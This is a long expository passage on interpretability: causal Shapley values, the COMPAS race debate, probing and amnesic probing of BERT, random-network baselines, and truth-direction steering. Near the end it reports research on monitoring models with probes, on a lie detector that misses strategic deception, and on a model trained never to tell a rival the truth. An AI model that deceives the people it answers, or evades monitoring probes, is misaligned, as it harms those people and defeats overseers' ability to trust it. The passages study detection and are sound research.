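Recent work has moved towards studying the causal relations among the real features. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their simulation, the glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise. The expected reading is 133 for both a diabetic who ate 20 grams and a healthy person who ate 120 grams. For a given reading, then, diabetes is less likely if the patient ate more carbohydrate.

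Shapley values based on conditioning therefore give a large breakfast a negative score, as if it protected people from diabetes. Martin and Haufe avoid this by intervening on the other features when scoring breakfast. If someone sets the glucose reading by hand, the reading is no longer evidence about diabetes, and breakfast gets no credit.

Their method requires a diagram of what causes what, which the data alone generally can't supply. It is also a method for explaining who has diabetes rather than a model's output. A good diagnostic model would lower its estimate of the chance of diabetes for someone who had eaten a large breakfast, so a correct explanation of its output would have to give breakfast a negative score.

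*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes and colleagues, 2020) combines the two questions by intervening on the real features and following the effects through to the model's output. For the model that copies x1, x2 gets credit only if changing x2 in the world would change x1, and therefore the output. If x2 influences x1, setting x2 to 1 raises the expected output to 0.9, and x2 gets 0.20 again. If x1 influences x2, or if a third factor influences both, setting x2 does not change x1, and x2 gets zero.

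### The Ramsey-style test on the same inputs

Andreas and Günther don't apply their Ramsey-style test to the inputs of AI models, so the working here extends it. Take the case where x1 and x2 always agree, and suppose an observer believes that x1, x2 and y are all 1. The observer also holds two general rules:

- If x2 is 1, then x1 is 1.
- If x1 is 1, then y is 1.

To test whether x2 explains y, the observer suspends the beliefs that x2 is 1 and that y is 1. They also have to suspend the belief that x1 is 1, since the second rule would otherwise give y again. This leaves only the two rules. When the observer supposes that x2 is 1, the first rule gives x1 and the second gives y, so x2 explains the output although the model doesn't use it. Supposing instead that y is 1 doesn't restore the belief that x2 is 1, because neither rule starts from y.

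But both rules also hold in reverse, because the inputs always agree and y is 1 only when x1 is 1. An observer who adds the reversed rules can reason from y to x1 and from x1 to x2, so the output now explains the input.

| Rules the observer holds | Does x2 explain y? | Does y explain x2? |
|---|---|---|
| x1 → y | No | No |
| x1 → y, x1 → x2 | No | No |
| x1 → y, x2 → x1 | Yes | No |
| All of these, and y → x1 | Yes | Yes |

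Every rule in the table is true and the model is the same in every row, so the verdicts depend only on which rules the observer has written down. If x1, x2 and y are all 0 instead of 1, the two verdicts in the third row swap, much as the missing shadow explained the missing tower.

Because x1 and x2 agree only 90% of the time, no exceptionless rule leads from x2 to x1, so x2 fails on a strict reading. But Andreas and Günther also allow rules that hold only other things being equal, which they rank below strict laws. An observer who treated the correlation as such a rule could again infer the output from x2 whenever both inputs are 1.

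Restricting the list to rules that describe how the model works would rule out x2, but as with the barometer, we can apply that restriction only if we already know that the model doesn't use x2.

Conditioning resembles this test. When x2 comes first in the order, the observer knows neither input, supposes that x2 is 1 and sees how much their expectation of the output rises. The Shapley value averages this rise with the change in the other order, where the observer already knows x1 and learns nothing more about the output from x2.

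### Race and the COMPAS scores

Chen and colleagues suggest one practical reason to credit a feature the model does not use. If a lender removes race from its model's inputs but the model partly reconstructs it from other features, conditioning may reveal this, though they note that simpler checks for correlation could too. The best-known argument about such a feature concerns COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime.

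In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, calculated the scores from the answers to 137 questions, which defendants gave or officials filled in from records. ProPublica noted that race was not one of the questions and that Northpointe kept its calculations secret.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* matched COMPAS scores from 2013 and 2014 in Broward County, Florida, with criminal records. It then fitted a logistic regression, which models how the odds of an outcome vary with several factors, to data on 6,172 defendants. The outcome was a medium or high score, meaning at least 5 out of 10. The factors were race, sex, age, number of prior offences, the seriousness of the charge, and whether the person reoffended within two years.

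Race predicted the score even when the regression included the other factors. ProPublica reported that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. For a separate score that predicts violent crime, the figure was 77%, based on 4,020 defendants.

These percentages describe one reference group. For a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences who faced a felony charge and did not reoffend, the regression estimates the chance of a medium or high score at about 18% if he is white and 26% if he is black, which is the 45% relative difference. For an otherwise similar man under 25, the chances are about 45% and 56%, a relative difference of 27%.

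Northpointe disputed the findings of ProPublica's analysis. ProPublica's main article said the analysis had "isolated the effect of race" from criminal history, age and gender, which is more than a regression of this kind can show. The reporters had only a few of the facts that went into the score, and any missing answer correlated with both race and the score could have made race predictive. Race would then be like x2, and the missing answer like x1.

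### What Rudin and colleagues found

In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) argued that ProPublica had mistaken the effects of age for those of race. In the Broward data, black defendants tended to be younger than white ones, and younger people get higher scores.

Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct how the COMPAS score depends on age. According to Northpointe's documentation, the score falls in a straight line as people get older. To check this, the researchers looked at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with no criminal history before their current arrest. These scores did not fall in a straight line. The general score fell by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33, 0.032 from 33 to 50, and 0.021 after that.

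The researchers then subtracted this age curve from each person's score and trained several kinds of model to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. The table gives the typical size of the errors, measured as root mean square error.

| Type of model | General score, without race | General score, with race | Violence score, without race | Violence score, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
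| Linear | 0.572 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.463 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosted trees | 0.520 | 0.506 | 0.450 | 0.439 |
| Support vector machine | 0.522 | 0.514 | 0.461 | 0.447 |

Race made little difference, and Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS depends on it at most weakly after accounting for age and criminal history. They also reproduced ProPublica's regression and got a large coefficient for race. But they argued that an accurate model of COMPAS that uses race doesn't prove that COMPAS uses race, especially when a model without race is almost as accurate.

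The objection is correct, but a feature can also fail to improve predictions of an output that depends on it. If x1 and x2 always agree, adding x2 to a model that already has x1 never improves its predictions, even when the output is a copy of x2. A small gain in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the score depends little on race or on close substitutes for it.

The gains are also less trivial than they look. Adding race reduced the error in all eight comparisons. In the linear model of the general score, the error fell by about as much as it would if two equally large groups differed by 0.2 points after allowing for everything else. By the researchers' age curve, being nearly four years younger would raise a young defendant's score by the same amount.

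ProPublica also has a good reply to the criticism by Rudin and colleagues that its regression assumed a straight-line effect of age. The published regression sorts defendants into three age bands, so it makes no such assumption. But it treats everyone under 25 as the same age, so age differences within the bands could still account for part of the gap. We can't tell how much from the published coefficients.

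Criminal history didn't account for much of the general score either. Once Rudin and colleagues had removed the effect of age, their criminal history data predicted the remainder poorly. They had no answers to the 12 questions about work and education or the 10 about drug use. They suggest that the score may depend on questions such as how hard a defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. They expect these answers to be highly correlated with race, so their results are still consistent with ProPublica's concern. They acknowledge that only the program's designers could verify their reconstruction.

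ProPublica's other main finding doesn't depend on the regression. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. Rudin and colleagues reply that a simple model using only age is just as unfair by this measure. That may be a reason to doubt the measure, or to doubt whether courts should rely so heavily on age, but it doesn't change the error rates.

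### Race as an input and as a cause of the inputs

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. The first is whether COMPAS uses race as an input. It doesn't, so changing the race on a defendant's file without changing the 137 answers would leave the score the same.

The other question is whether race is a cause of the answers. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, or employers are less willing to hire them, then being black can raise a person's score through their arrest record or employment history. Karimi (2026), in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, similarly distinguishes questions about a model's workings from questions about biases in the world, such as why most successful applicants are male. Nobody can answer the second kind by inspecting the model.

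Race may affect a person's arrests but, as Rudin and colleagues point out, it doesn't cause a person's age. If the gap in scores came entirely from age, race would predict the score without causing it in either sense. If the gap came from arrests that reflect unequal policing, race would be a cause of the score, though not an input.

ProPublica's regression couldn't separate these possibilities. It compared people with the same number of prior offences, which by design excluded any effect that race has through that number. Race could therefore have had a large effect on the score even if its coefficient had been zero, just as it could have had none despite the positive coefficient. The regression also adjusted for whether people reoffended later. That makes sense for testing whether COMPAS treats people with the same future conduct alike, but later conduct can't have caused an earlier score.

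### Finding causes among dependent features

Several methods try to find what causes a model's output when the features depend on each other. In *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, Khademi and Honavar (2020) use a record of inputs and outputs to estimate the average effect of each input in turn, as if it were a medical treatment. This works only if the record is varied enough and no hidden factor influences both the input and the output.

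The model that copies x1 shows why variety matters. When x1 and x2 agree in 90% of cases, the output always matches x1 in the other 10%, so an observer can identify the cause without running the model. If the inputs always agreed, the observer would have to run the model on a case where they differ, such as x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. For COMPAS, the requirement about hidden factors is harder to meet because outsiders can't see most of the questionnaire answers.

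Sani and colleagues allow for hidden factors. Their method takes a model's outputs and a list of features that people can recognise, and tests which of these are statistically independent of each other, and under what conditions. From these patterns, an algorithm infers which features might cause the output and which only share a cause with it.

Sani and colleagues tested this on 5,000 simulated images of bars, circles and rectangles. Vertical bars and circles made a certain label more likely. Rectangles had no effect on the label, but they appeared more often alongside circles and horizontal bars. A neural network learned to predict the label with 81% accuracy. The researchers then left circles off the list of features, as if an investigator had overlooked them. The algorithm correctly identified vertical bars as a possible cause of the network's output and rectangles as only sharing a hidden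 cause with it.

It could do this because of the horizontal bars. If rectangles affected the output, horizontal bars would also help predict it, since they make rectangles more likely. In the simulation, if we already know whether there is a vertical bar, horizontal bars help predict the label only when we also know whether there is a rectangle. Similarly, breakfast becomes informative about diabetes once we know the glucose reading.

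The method gave plausible results for two networks that classify real images, but these are hard to check because nobody knows the true causes of the networks' outputs. For the network that sorted birds into nine groups, the most stable candidate causes were wing shape and wing pattern. For the network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays, they were fluid around the lung, partial lung collapse and abnormal patches in the lung. The X-ray study used only 239 images. The method can often show only that a feature may be a cause, but its great advantage is that it needs no access to the model, so auditors could try it on secret programs.

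Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, use Halpern and Pearl's theory of actual causes to look for the causes of a single output. Roughly, a set of features caused an output if changing those features, possibly with some other features held at their actual values, would have changed the output, and no smaller set would do. The researchers must supply a model of how the features influence each other, and every feature must be true or false.

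In their example, a bank's network gives an applicant a default risk of 0.66, and 0.5 or above counts as high. The applicant has a high income, high expenses, negative cash flow and no guarantor, but no unsecured debt exposure. With low expenses, the risk would have been 0.41, so high expenses are a cause. Correcting the cash flow alone would not have helped, because under the assumed equations this applicant would then have acquired unsecured exposure. If the exposure is held at its actual value, correcting the cash flow brings the risk below 0.5, so negative cash flow is also a cause.

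Strobel and colleagues also studied a network that flags households receiving US food assistance for checks on whether their benefits are correct. Using a model of the features based on the programme's regulations, they found a median of 23 causes per flagged household. When they treated the features as independent, the median rose to 50, and they classed 14.9% of the causes as spurious.

A cause is "spurious" here if it no longer counts as a cause once we take into account the assumed links between features. Someone who typed the changed values into the network might still see its output change. That would be a real effect for a programmer who wants to know what the network responds to, but it could be useless to a household that wants to know how it could have avoided a check, because in real life changing one circumstance often changes others.

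## Probes: information a model holds but may not use

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for features there as well as in its inputs, usually with a probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict a property from that activity. A probe can show that a model holds some information, but the model's output may not depend on it.

### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model registers the tense of a sentence. They run the model on a few thousand sentences whose tense they know and, for each one, record the model's state at one layer as a list of numbers. They then train a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict the tense from these numbers, without changing the model. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "past" if the total is above a threshold. The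 weights define a direction in the model's activity. The probe's accuracy is the share of new sentences it classifies correctly.

High accuracy means that the property is *decodable*, so a probe of this kind can recover it from the model's state. But an accuracy figure means little without a baseline. If 86% of the words in a text aren't names, a probe for names can score 86% by always answering "not a name".

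A probe may also learn the task by itself instead of finding the answer in the model. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a *control task*, in which every word gets a fixed, arbitrary label, such as 3 for "dog". *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) explains that probes often do well on such tasks because the model's state identifies the word and the probe can memorise its label. Hewitt and Liang therefore measured a probe's *selectivity*, which *Pareto Probing* (2020) defines as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 90% on parts of speech and 75% on arbitrary labels has a selectivity of 15 points.

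Even a very selective probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. In the circuit described earlier, a probe could always tell from D1 whether the first pair of objects matches, although no other part of the circuit reads D1. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) proves the general point in Pearl's notation. There are models from which a probe can decode a property M even though, for any two values of M,

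P(output | do(M = m₁)) = P(output | do(M = m₂))

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that many probes can be equally accurate while relying on different directions, and their accuracy doesn't show which of these directions the model uses, if any.

### Decoding a property that could not help

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a model would hold information that was useless for its task. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers took a standard collection of 392,702 sentence pairs and kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense could not help a model trained on these pairs, because it never varied. They built similar sets, one with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects.

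For comparison, they trained the same kinds of model on the same number of pairs from the full collection, where the property did vary. They then trained probes on a separate set of sentences. No word that carried the property, such as a particular verb, appeared in both the training and test sentences, so the probes couldn't succeed by memorising those words.

The table gives the probes' accuracy for one type of model, a recurrent network that averages its states over the sentence. Guessing would score 50%.

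| Property | Ready-made word vectors, property varied | Ready-made word vectors, property constant | Random word vectors, property varied | Random word vectors, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Within each pair of columns, the probes did almost equally well whether or not the property could have helped the model. Much of the information came from the word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words when they enter the model. Other researchers had trained these on a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the probes did much worse but still beat guessing by 13 to 19 points.

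The researchers had more control in an artificial task, where the network had to determine whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c into a random half of the strings, so its presence was unrelated to the right answer. Probes still detected the c well above chance. The probes did worse on networks with fewer units, although these networks performed the main task just as well, which suggests that a network with spare capacity keeps information it doesn't need.

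These experiments show that a property can be decodable without having been useful in training, but they don't show that the trained models ignored it. A model trained only on past-tense sentences has never been penalised for reacting to tense, so its answer might well change if it were given a present-tense sentence. Ravichander and colleagues suggested intervening on models' internal activity to find out what the models rely on.

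### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar and colleagues tested whether BERT, a 2018 language model that predicts words from their context, uses a property encoded in its internal activity. They removed the property and checked whether BERT became worse at predicting words.

Their method starts with an ordinary linear probe. Suppose the probe relies on a single direction w, scaled to have length 1. The researchers replace each state h with

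h′ = h − (w · h)w

which has no component along w, so that probe no longer works. Another probe may still find the property in a different direction, so they train a new one on the altered states, remove its direction too, and continue until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the commonest label. For a property with many possible values, each round removes one direction per value. Removing the 12 coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, took 22 rounds and 264 directions.

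Removing that much of a model's state could hurt its performance whatever the removed directions represent. One control was to remove the same number of random directions. Another was to give the model back the correct values of the property and retrain its final step. If performance recovered, the damage probably came from losing that property.

In the first experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict and got about 94% right before any removal.

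| Property | Probe's accuracy | Commonest label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after random removal | Word accuracy after removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Fine parts of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Types of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
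| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Probes could detect where phrases began and ended, yet removing this information slightly improved BERT's predictions. Removing coarse parts of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by only about 4. When the researchers restored the parts of speech, accuracy rose to 97%.

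The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than it looks, because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's state leaves almost nothing, and removing dimensions at random did nearly as much damage. The paper also reports that probe accuracy was uncorrelated with a property's importance, but six properties are too few to settle that.

The finding about phrases depends on the word being visible in BERT's input. In a second experiment the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's original training, and accuracy before any removal was 57.7%. Removing the starts of phrases lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and removing the ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. By the researchers' standard, BERT used phrase boundaries slightly in this experiment. The effect was larger when they removed the boundaries from certain middle layers. Whether a model "uses" a property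 therefore depends on the task and the layer.

The effect also varied by type of word. With the word hidden, removing information about coarse parts of speech reduced BERT's accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT began to replace short grammatical words with unrelated ones, such as "rotate" for "and".

Elazar and colleagues warn that their method removes only what a linear probe can find, so BERT might still use the property in a form that such probes miss. After they removed part-of-speech information from an early layer, probes on later layers could often recover most of it, much as backup components can hide the effect of an ablation. The method may also remove other properties that correlate with the target. Later work, including *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), has tried to make the removal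 more precise.

More recent experiments have found similar gaps between what probes can read and what models use:

- *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied small models trained on sequences of brackets. Their behaviour depended less on the directions that probes found than on a simple pattern of attention, in which each closing bracket attends to the latest opening bracket that is still unclosed.
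- *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) decoded which broader category a word belongs to in four models. In one of them, Qwen3 14B, the decoding was often reasonably accurate, but the directions had little control over the model's predictions.
- In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe worked well across roughly the first 16 layers of a model called Chameleon-7B. Interventions along the same direction had by far their clearest effect at one of these, layer 5. The probe was perfectly accurate there, but its accuracy alone would not have singled that layer out.

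### What the two accounts conclude

On the causal account, a decodable property that the model doesn't use explains nothing about its output. Its presence may still need explaining, and Ravichander and colleagues attribute it partly to the word vectors.

Andreas and Günther don't discuss probes, so applying their Ramsey-style test here extends their work. Decodability alone isn't enough to pass the test. It gives an observer a rule for inferring the property from the model's activity, but the observer also needs a rule for inferring the output from the property.

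In the artificial task, when the letter c appears at random, it is decodable but fails both tests. No rule connects it with the network's answer, so knowing that there is a c doesn't let an observer infer the answer.

In another version of the task, Ravichander and colleagues inserted c into both strings whenever the strings began with the same letter. If a network always gets these examples right, the rule "if both strings contain c, the network answers yes" has no exceptions. An observer who accepts this rule can infer the answer from the c, so by the Ramsey-style test the c explains the answer. But the network may have learned either to look for c or to compare the first letters and ignore c. The causal account leaves both possibilities open until someone runs the network on two strings that contain c but begin with different letters.

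### Probes on untrained networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the photographs. The analysis made so many comparisons, without correcting for their number, that some were bound to succeed by chance.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, collect similar results from research on AI models. Their counterpart of the dead salmon is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. They cite studies in which each of these methods produced plausible findings in such networks:

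- maps that highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter most
- probes
- sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set
- searches for circuits
- causal abstraction, which matches a network's states to the steps of an algorithm

The last two usually involve interventions, so intervening doesn't guarantee protection. Probes give good results on random networks because a random network still passes on a scrambled version of its input, and a probe can often unscramble enough of it to find the property.

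Méloux and colleagues propose comparing every finding with what the same method finds in randomised copies of the network. If B is the number of copies, then

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

A small p means that a random network would rarely do as well as the trained one. The test used 20 copies, so the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. The trained network must therefore beat every copy to meet the usual threshold of 0.05.

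They tried the test on three probing tasks. In the first, probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but the results were not significantly better than for the randomised copies at any layer. In the second, probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers, where their accuracy was also highest. The third tested whether probes on Pythia-160m, a small language model, could predict a place's coordinates from its name. Here the copies kept the original word vectors, which already contained some geographical information. The model's final layers still passed, so training had added something beyond what was in the word vectors.

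This test is a better baseline than guessing, but it shows only whether training made a property easier to decode, not whether the model uses it. D1 might pass in a trained circuit even if nothing uses it. A property can also fail the test and still matter, since a model may rely on something that random networks preserve equally well, such as the identity of a word in the input. Méloux and colleagues call correcting such errors "a very low bar". They want researchers to state which questions an explanation should answer, including questions about interventions, and to report how uncertain the answers are.

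### Neurons as reasons

*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (Hornischer and Leitgeb, 2025) bases a method for interpreting neural networks on a theory of reasons for belief. It treats each neuron as a reason that "speaks for" some propositions and against others. This language is close to the Ramsey-style account, because a reason here is something that changes what a person should believe.

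The method begins with a set of situations, such as 1,024 images of handwritten digits with their correct labels. A neuron's *reasons vector* lists its activation in each situation. To find out what the neuron speaks for, we start with a probability for each situation, multiply it by e raised to the neuron's activation there, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The strength with which the neuron speaks for a proposition is

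½ log (new odds of the proposition / old odds)

Suppose there are four equally likely images, two of which show a 3. A neuron has activations of 2 and 1 for the two 3s, and 0 for the others. Raising e to each activation gives multipliers of about 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1. Weighting the images by these multipliers raises the probability that the image shows a 3 from 0.5 to about 0.83, so the odds rise from 1 to about 5.05. Half the natural logarithm of 5.05 is about 0.81. A negative result would mean that higher activation is evidence against the image being a 3.

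A neuron that always had the same activation would get a strength of zero, while one that was active only for 3s would get a high strength even if no other part of the network used its output. Like a probe, the calculation measures how a neuron's activity relates to a property of the input. For a group of neurons, Hornischer and Leitgeb add the vectors.

However, they do test their readings by intervening. In a network that classified digits with over 99% accuracy, they took correctly labelled images of each digit and changed the 20 neurons in one layer that gave the strongest evidence against that digit. They replaced each neuron's activation a with m − 3a, where m was its average activation. For nine of the ten digits, this changed the network's answer every time. Making the network give a particular wrong answer was harder, and a similar intervention worked about 60% of the time for seven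 of the digits.

In a second experiment, they looked for neurons that indicated positive or negative sentiment in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, as it classified film reviews. For reviews the model had correctly classified as positive, they changed the five last-layer neurons that most strongly indicated positive sentiment and set the five that most strongly indicated negative sentiment to their average values. This reversed the model's answer in 97.9% of cases. The equivalent intervention on negative reviews reversed it in 98.6%.

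These results are evidence that the chosen groups of neurons affect the output, but the interventions were drastic. The sentiment experiment replaced each neuron's activation a with m − 5a, where m is the neuron's average activation, so a neuron with an average of 1 and a current activation of 2 would be set to −9. The layer also comes just before the output, so most large changes to it are likely to affect the output. A comparison with randomly chosen neurons, like the random directions in Elazar and colleagues' study, is needed to show how much of the effect depends on choosing neurons by their reasons.

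Hornischer and Leitgeb also trained a digit network to give its output neurons stronger reasons for the right answers. It was then more accurate than an ordinary network under deliberately misleading noise, at 44.6% against 27.1% at the highest noise level they report. This is a practical benefit, but it doesn't show that the reasons explain the network's answers.

### When detection is enough

Some uses of probes don't require explaining the model's output. For example, a company might want to detect when someone asks its model for help with a cyberattack. A probe on the model's internal activity takes little extra compute, because the model has to compute that activity anyway. If the probe reliably flags such requests, the company can block them, whether or not the model's answer depends on the information the probe reads.

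Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from December 2025, defends this attitude more generally. The company's interpretability team had hoped to reverse-engineer entire networks but was disappointed by its own and others' progress. It now recommends choosing a measurable task that stands in for a larger safety goal, trying the simplest methods first, and judging them by how well they do the task. It lists probing among the simple methods. The team also argues that researchers can do useful work with a very incomplete understanding of a model.

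This is a good argument for using probes, but it does not show that prediction amounts to explanation. The essay defines interpretability as understanding or explaining a model's behaviour, and puts uses such as monitoring in a separate category called "model internals". It says researchers who claim to understand something should test the claim with a prediction, for example about what an intervention will do.

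Some disagree with the change of priorities. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it much easier to work out what is happening. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to judging tools such as probes by a chosen measure of success. Google DeepMind recognises that a tool can do well on such a measure and still fail elsewhere. It gives the example of a lie detector that catches only open admissions such as "I should lie now". The detector would do perfectly on a test made up of such cases but miss a model that deceives strategically. Google DeepMind therefore tells researchers to ask what would happen on different data.

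### Probes on changed data

The two correlated inputs from the COMPAS section show how a probe can fail. Suppose a model's internal activity records x1, and someone trains a probe on that activity to detect x2. If the two inputs agree in 90% of the training cases, the probe can be 90% accurate by reading x1. If the inputs later become independent, the probe's accuracy drops to 50%, even though neither the model nor the probe has changed.

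A probe can be reliable even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. A probe on the unused D1 would keep working on new data, because D1 is right about the first pair for every input. To detect a property reliably, a probe should read activity that the property itself produces. Whether that activity then affects the output matters for forecasting or changing what the model does.

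Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether probes built from more understandable features would work better on data that differed from their training data. Three of the researchers later helped write the Google DeepMind essay. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each task, they compared probes limited to a few features from a sparse autoencoder with ordinary linear probes and several other standard methods. They hoped these features would correspond to recognisable concepts and so be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

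For eight of the tasks, the probes were trained on ordinary examples and tested on altered ones. Depending on the task, the alterations changed the language of the text, changed people's names, or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The sparse-autoencoder probes often did worse than ordinary linear probes on the altered examples.

To find out why, the researchers used language models to describe the features behind three of the failures and rank them by relevance. One probe was supposed to detect the phrase "living room". Its eight features included one for mentions of living rooms, but also one for objects and materials used in scientific experiments. On the altered examples, keeping only the most relevant feature added 0.024 to the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The same change added 0.052 in a second task, but the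 researchers concluded that the third task needed all eight features.

The living-room case supports the worry that a probe may rely on features that merely accompany the property in its training data. But the study as a whole doesn't show that understanding makes probes more robust, since the supposedly more understandable probes generalised worse. Kantamneni and colleagues also didn't compare features the model uses with features it doesn't, so their results can't show whether choosing causal features would have helped.

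*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites a finding that very accurate probes can rely on the format of a task instead of the property they are supposed to detect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports another failure, in models that answer questions from either an ally or a rival. A probe for the truth, trained in the usual way on conversations with allies, collapsed on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the truth perfectly, so the models still held the information when they answered rivals.

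One of the models had learned never to tell a rival the truth. The researchers pushed its activity along the second probe's direction, at strengths of up to 8.6% of the activity's typical size. The model still gave rivals no truthful answers in 1,000 conversations at each strength. Although the researchers could reliably read the truth from this direction, pushing along it at these strengths had no detectable effect on the model's answers to rivals.

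## Truth directions and sparse-autoencoder features: detecting a concept and changing an output

Researchers can use the direction that a probe finds to detect a concept, by measuring how far the model's state lies along it, or to steer the model's output, by adding the direction to the state. Early studies of truth in language models showed that a direction that detects a concept well may not steer the output well.

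### Two ways to find a truth direction

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2 models simple statements, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China", and looked for directions that separate true statements from false ones.

One method takes the average state for true statements and subtracts the average state for false ones. The result, the *mean difference*, points from the middle of one group to the middle of the other. Another method, logistic regression, looks for the weights that best separate the two groups. Marks and Tegmark prove that, with unlimited data and the same bell-shaped spread in both groups, the regression's direction w is proportional to

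Σ⁻¹d

where d is the mean difference and Σ records how states vary within each group. The regression therefore tilts away from directions in which states vary a lot for reasons unrelated to truth.

Suppose a state consists of two numbers. True statements produce (1.5, 0.5) or (0.5, −0.5), and false ones produce (−0.5, 0.5) or (−1.5, −0.5). The first number is 1 for true or −1 for false, plus the second number, which is unrelated to truth. The group averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the mean difference is (2, 0). The regression finds the direction (1, −1), which removes the second number's effect by subtracting it from the first, giving exactly 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. Both methods classify all four states correctly.

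To steer the model, Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it to the average activation for false statements gives the same probe score as the average activation for true statements. In the example, the steps are (2, 0) and (1, −1).

| False state | After the mean-difference step | After the regression step |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| (−1.5, −0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, −1.5) |

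The mean-difference step always produces a state that some true statement would produce. The regression step does so only in the first row, and in the second row it produces a state that no statement would produce.

If the later layers output "true" whenever the first number is positive, the mean-difference step changes both answers and the regression step changes only one. If the later layers also subtract the second number from the first, both steps change both answers. Which direction steers better depends on how the later layers use the two numbers, which the probes' accuracy doesn't measure.

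### Equal accuracy, unequal effects

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons of numbers, then tested them on statements about translations, such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'". In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, every kind of probe was more than 95% accurate.

They then asked the models to label the translations as true or false, and added or subtracted each direction at points where earlier interventions had located the relevant information. If D is the probability of answering "true" minus the probability of answering "false", the effect on false statements is

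(D after steering − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means steering did nothing. An effect of 1 means the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it normally labels true statements true. When steering is applied to true statements instead, an effect of 1 means the model labeled them false as confidently as it normally labels false statements false.

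| Training data | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| "Larger than" | Regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Mean difference | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
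| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Mean difference | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |

In the smaller model, the mean difference had roughly three to six times the effect of the regression direction. Adding the "smaller than" statements made the probes more accurate on translations but their directions worse at steering. In the larger model, the two methods differed much less, and the regression direction sometimes did slightly better.

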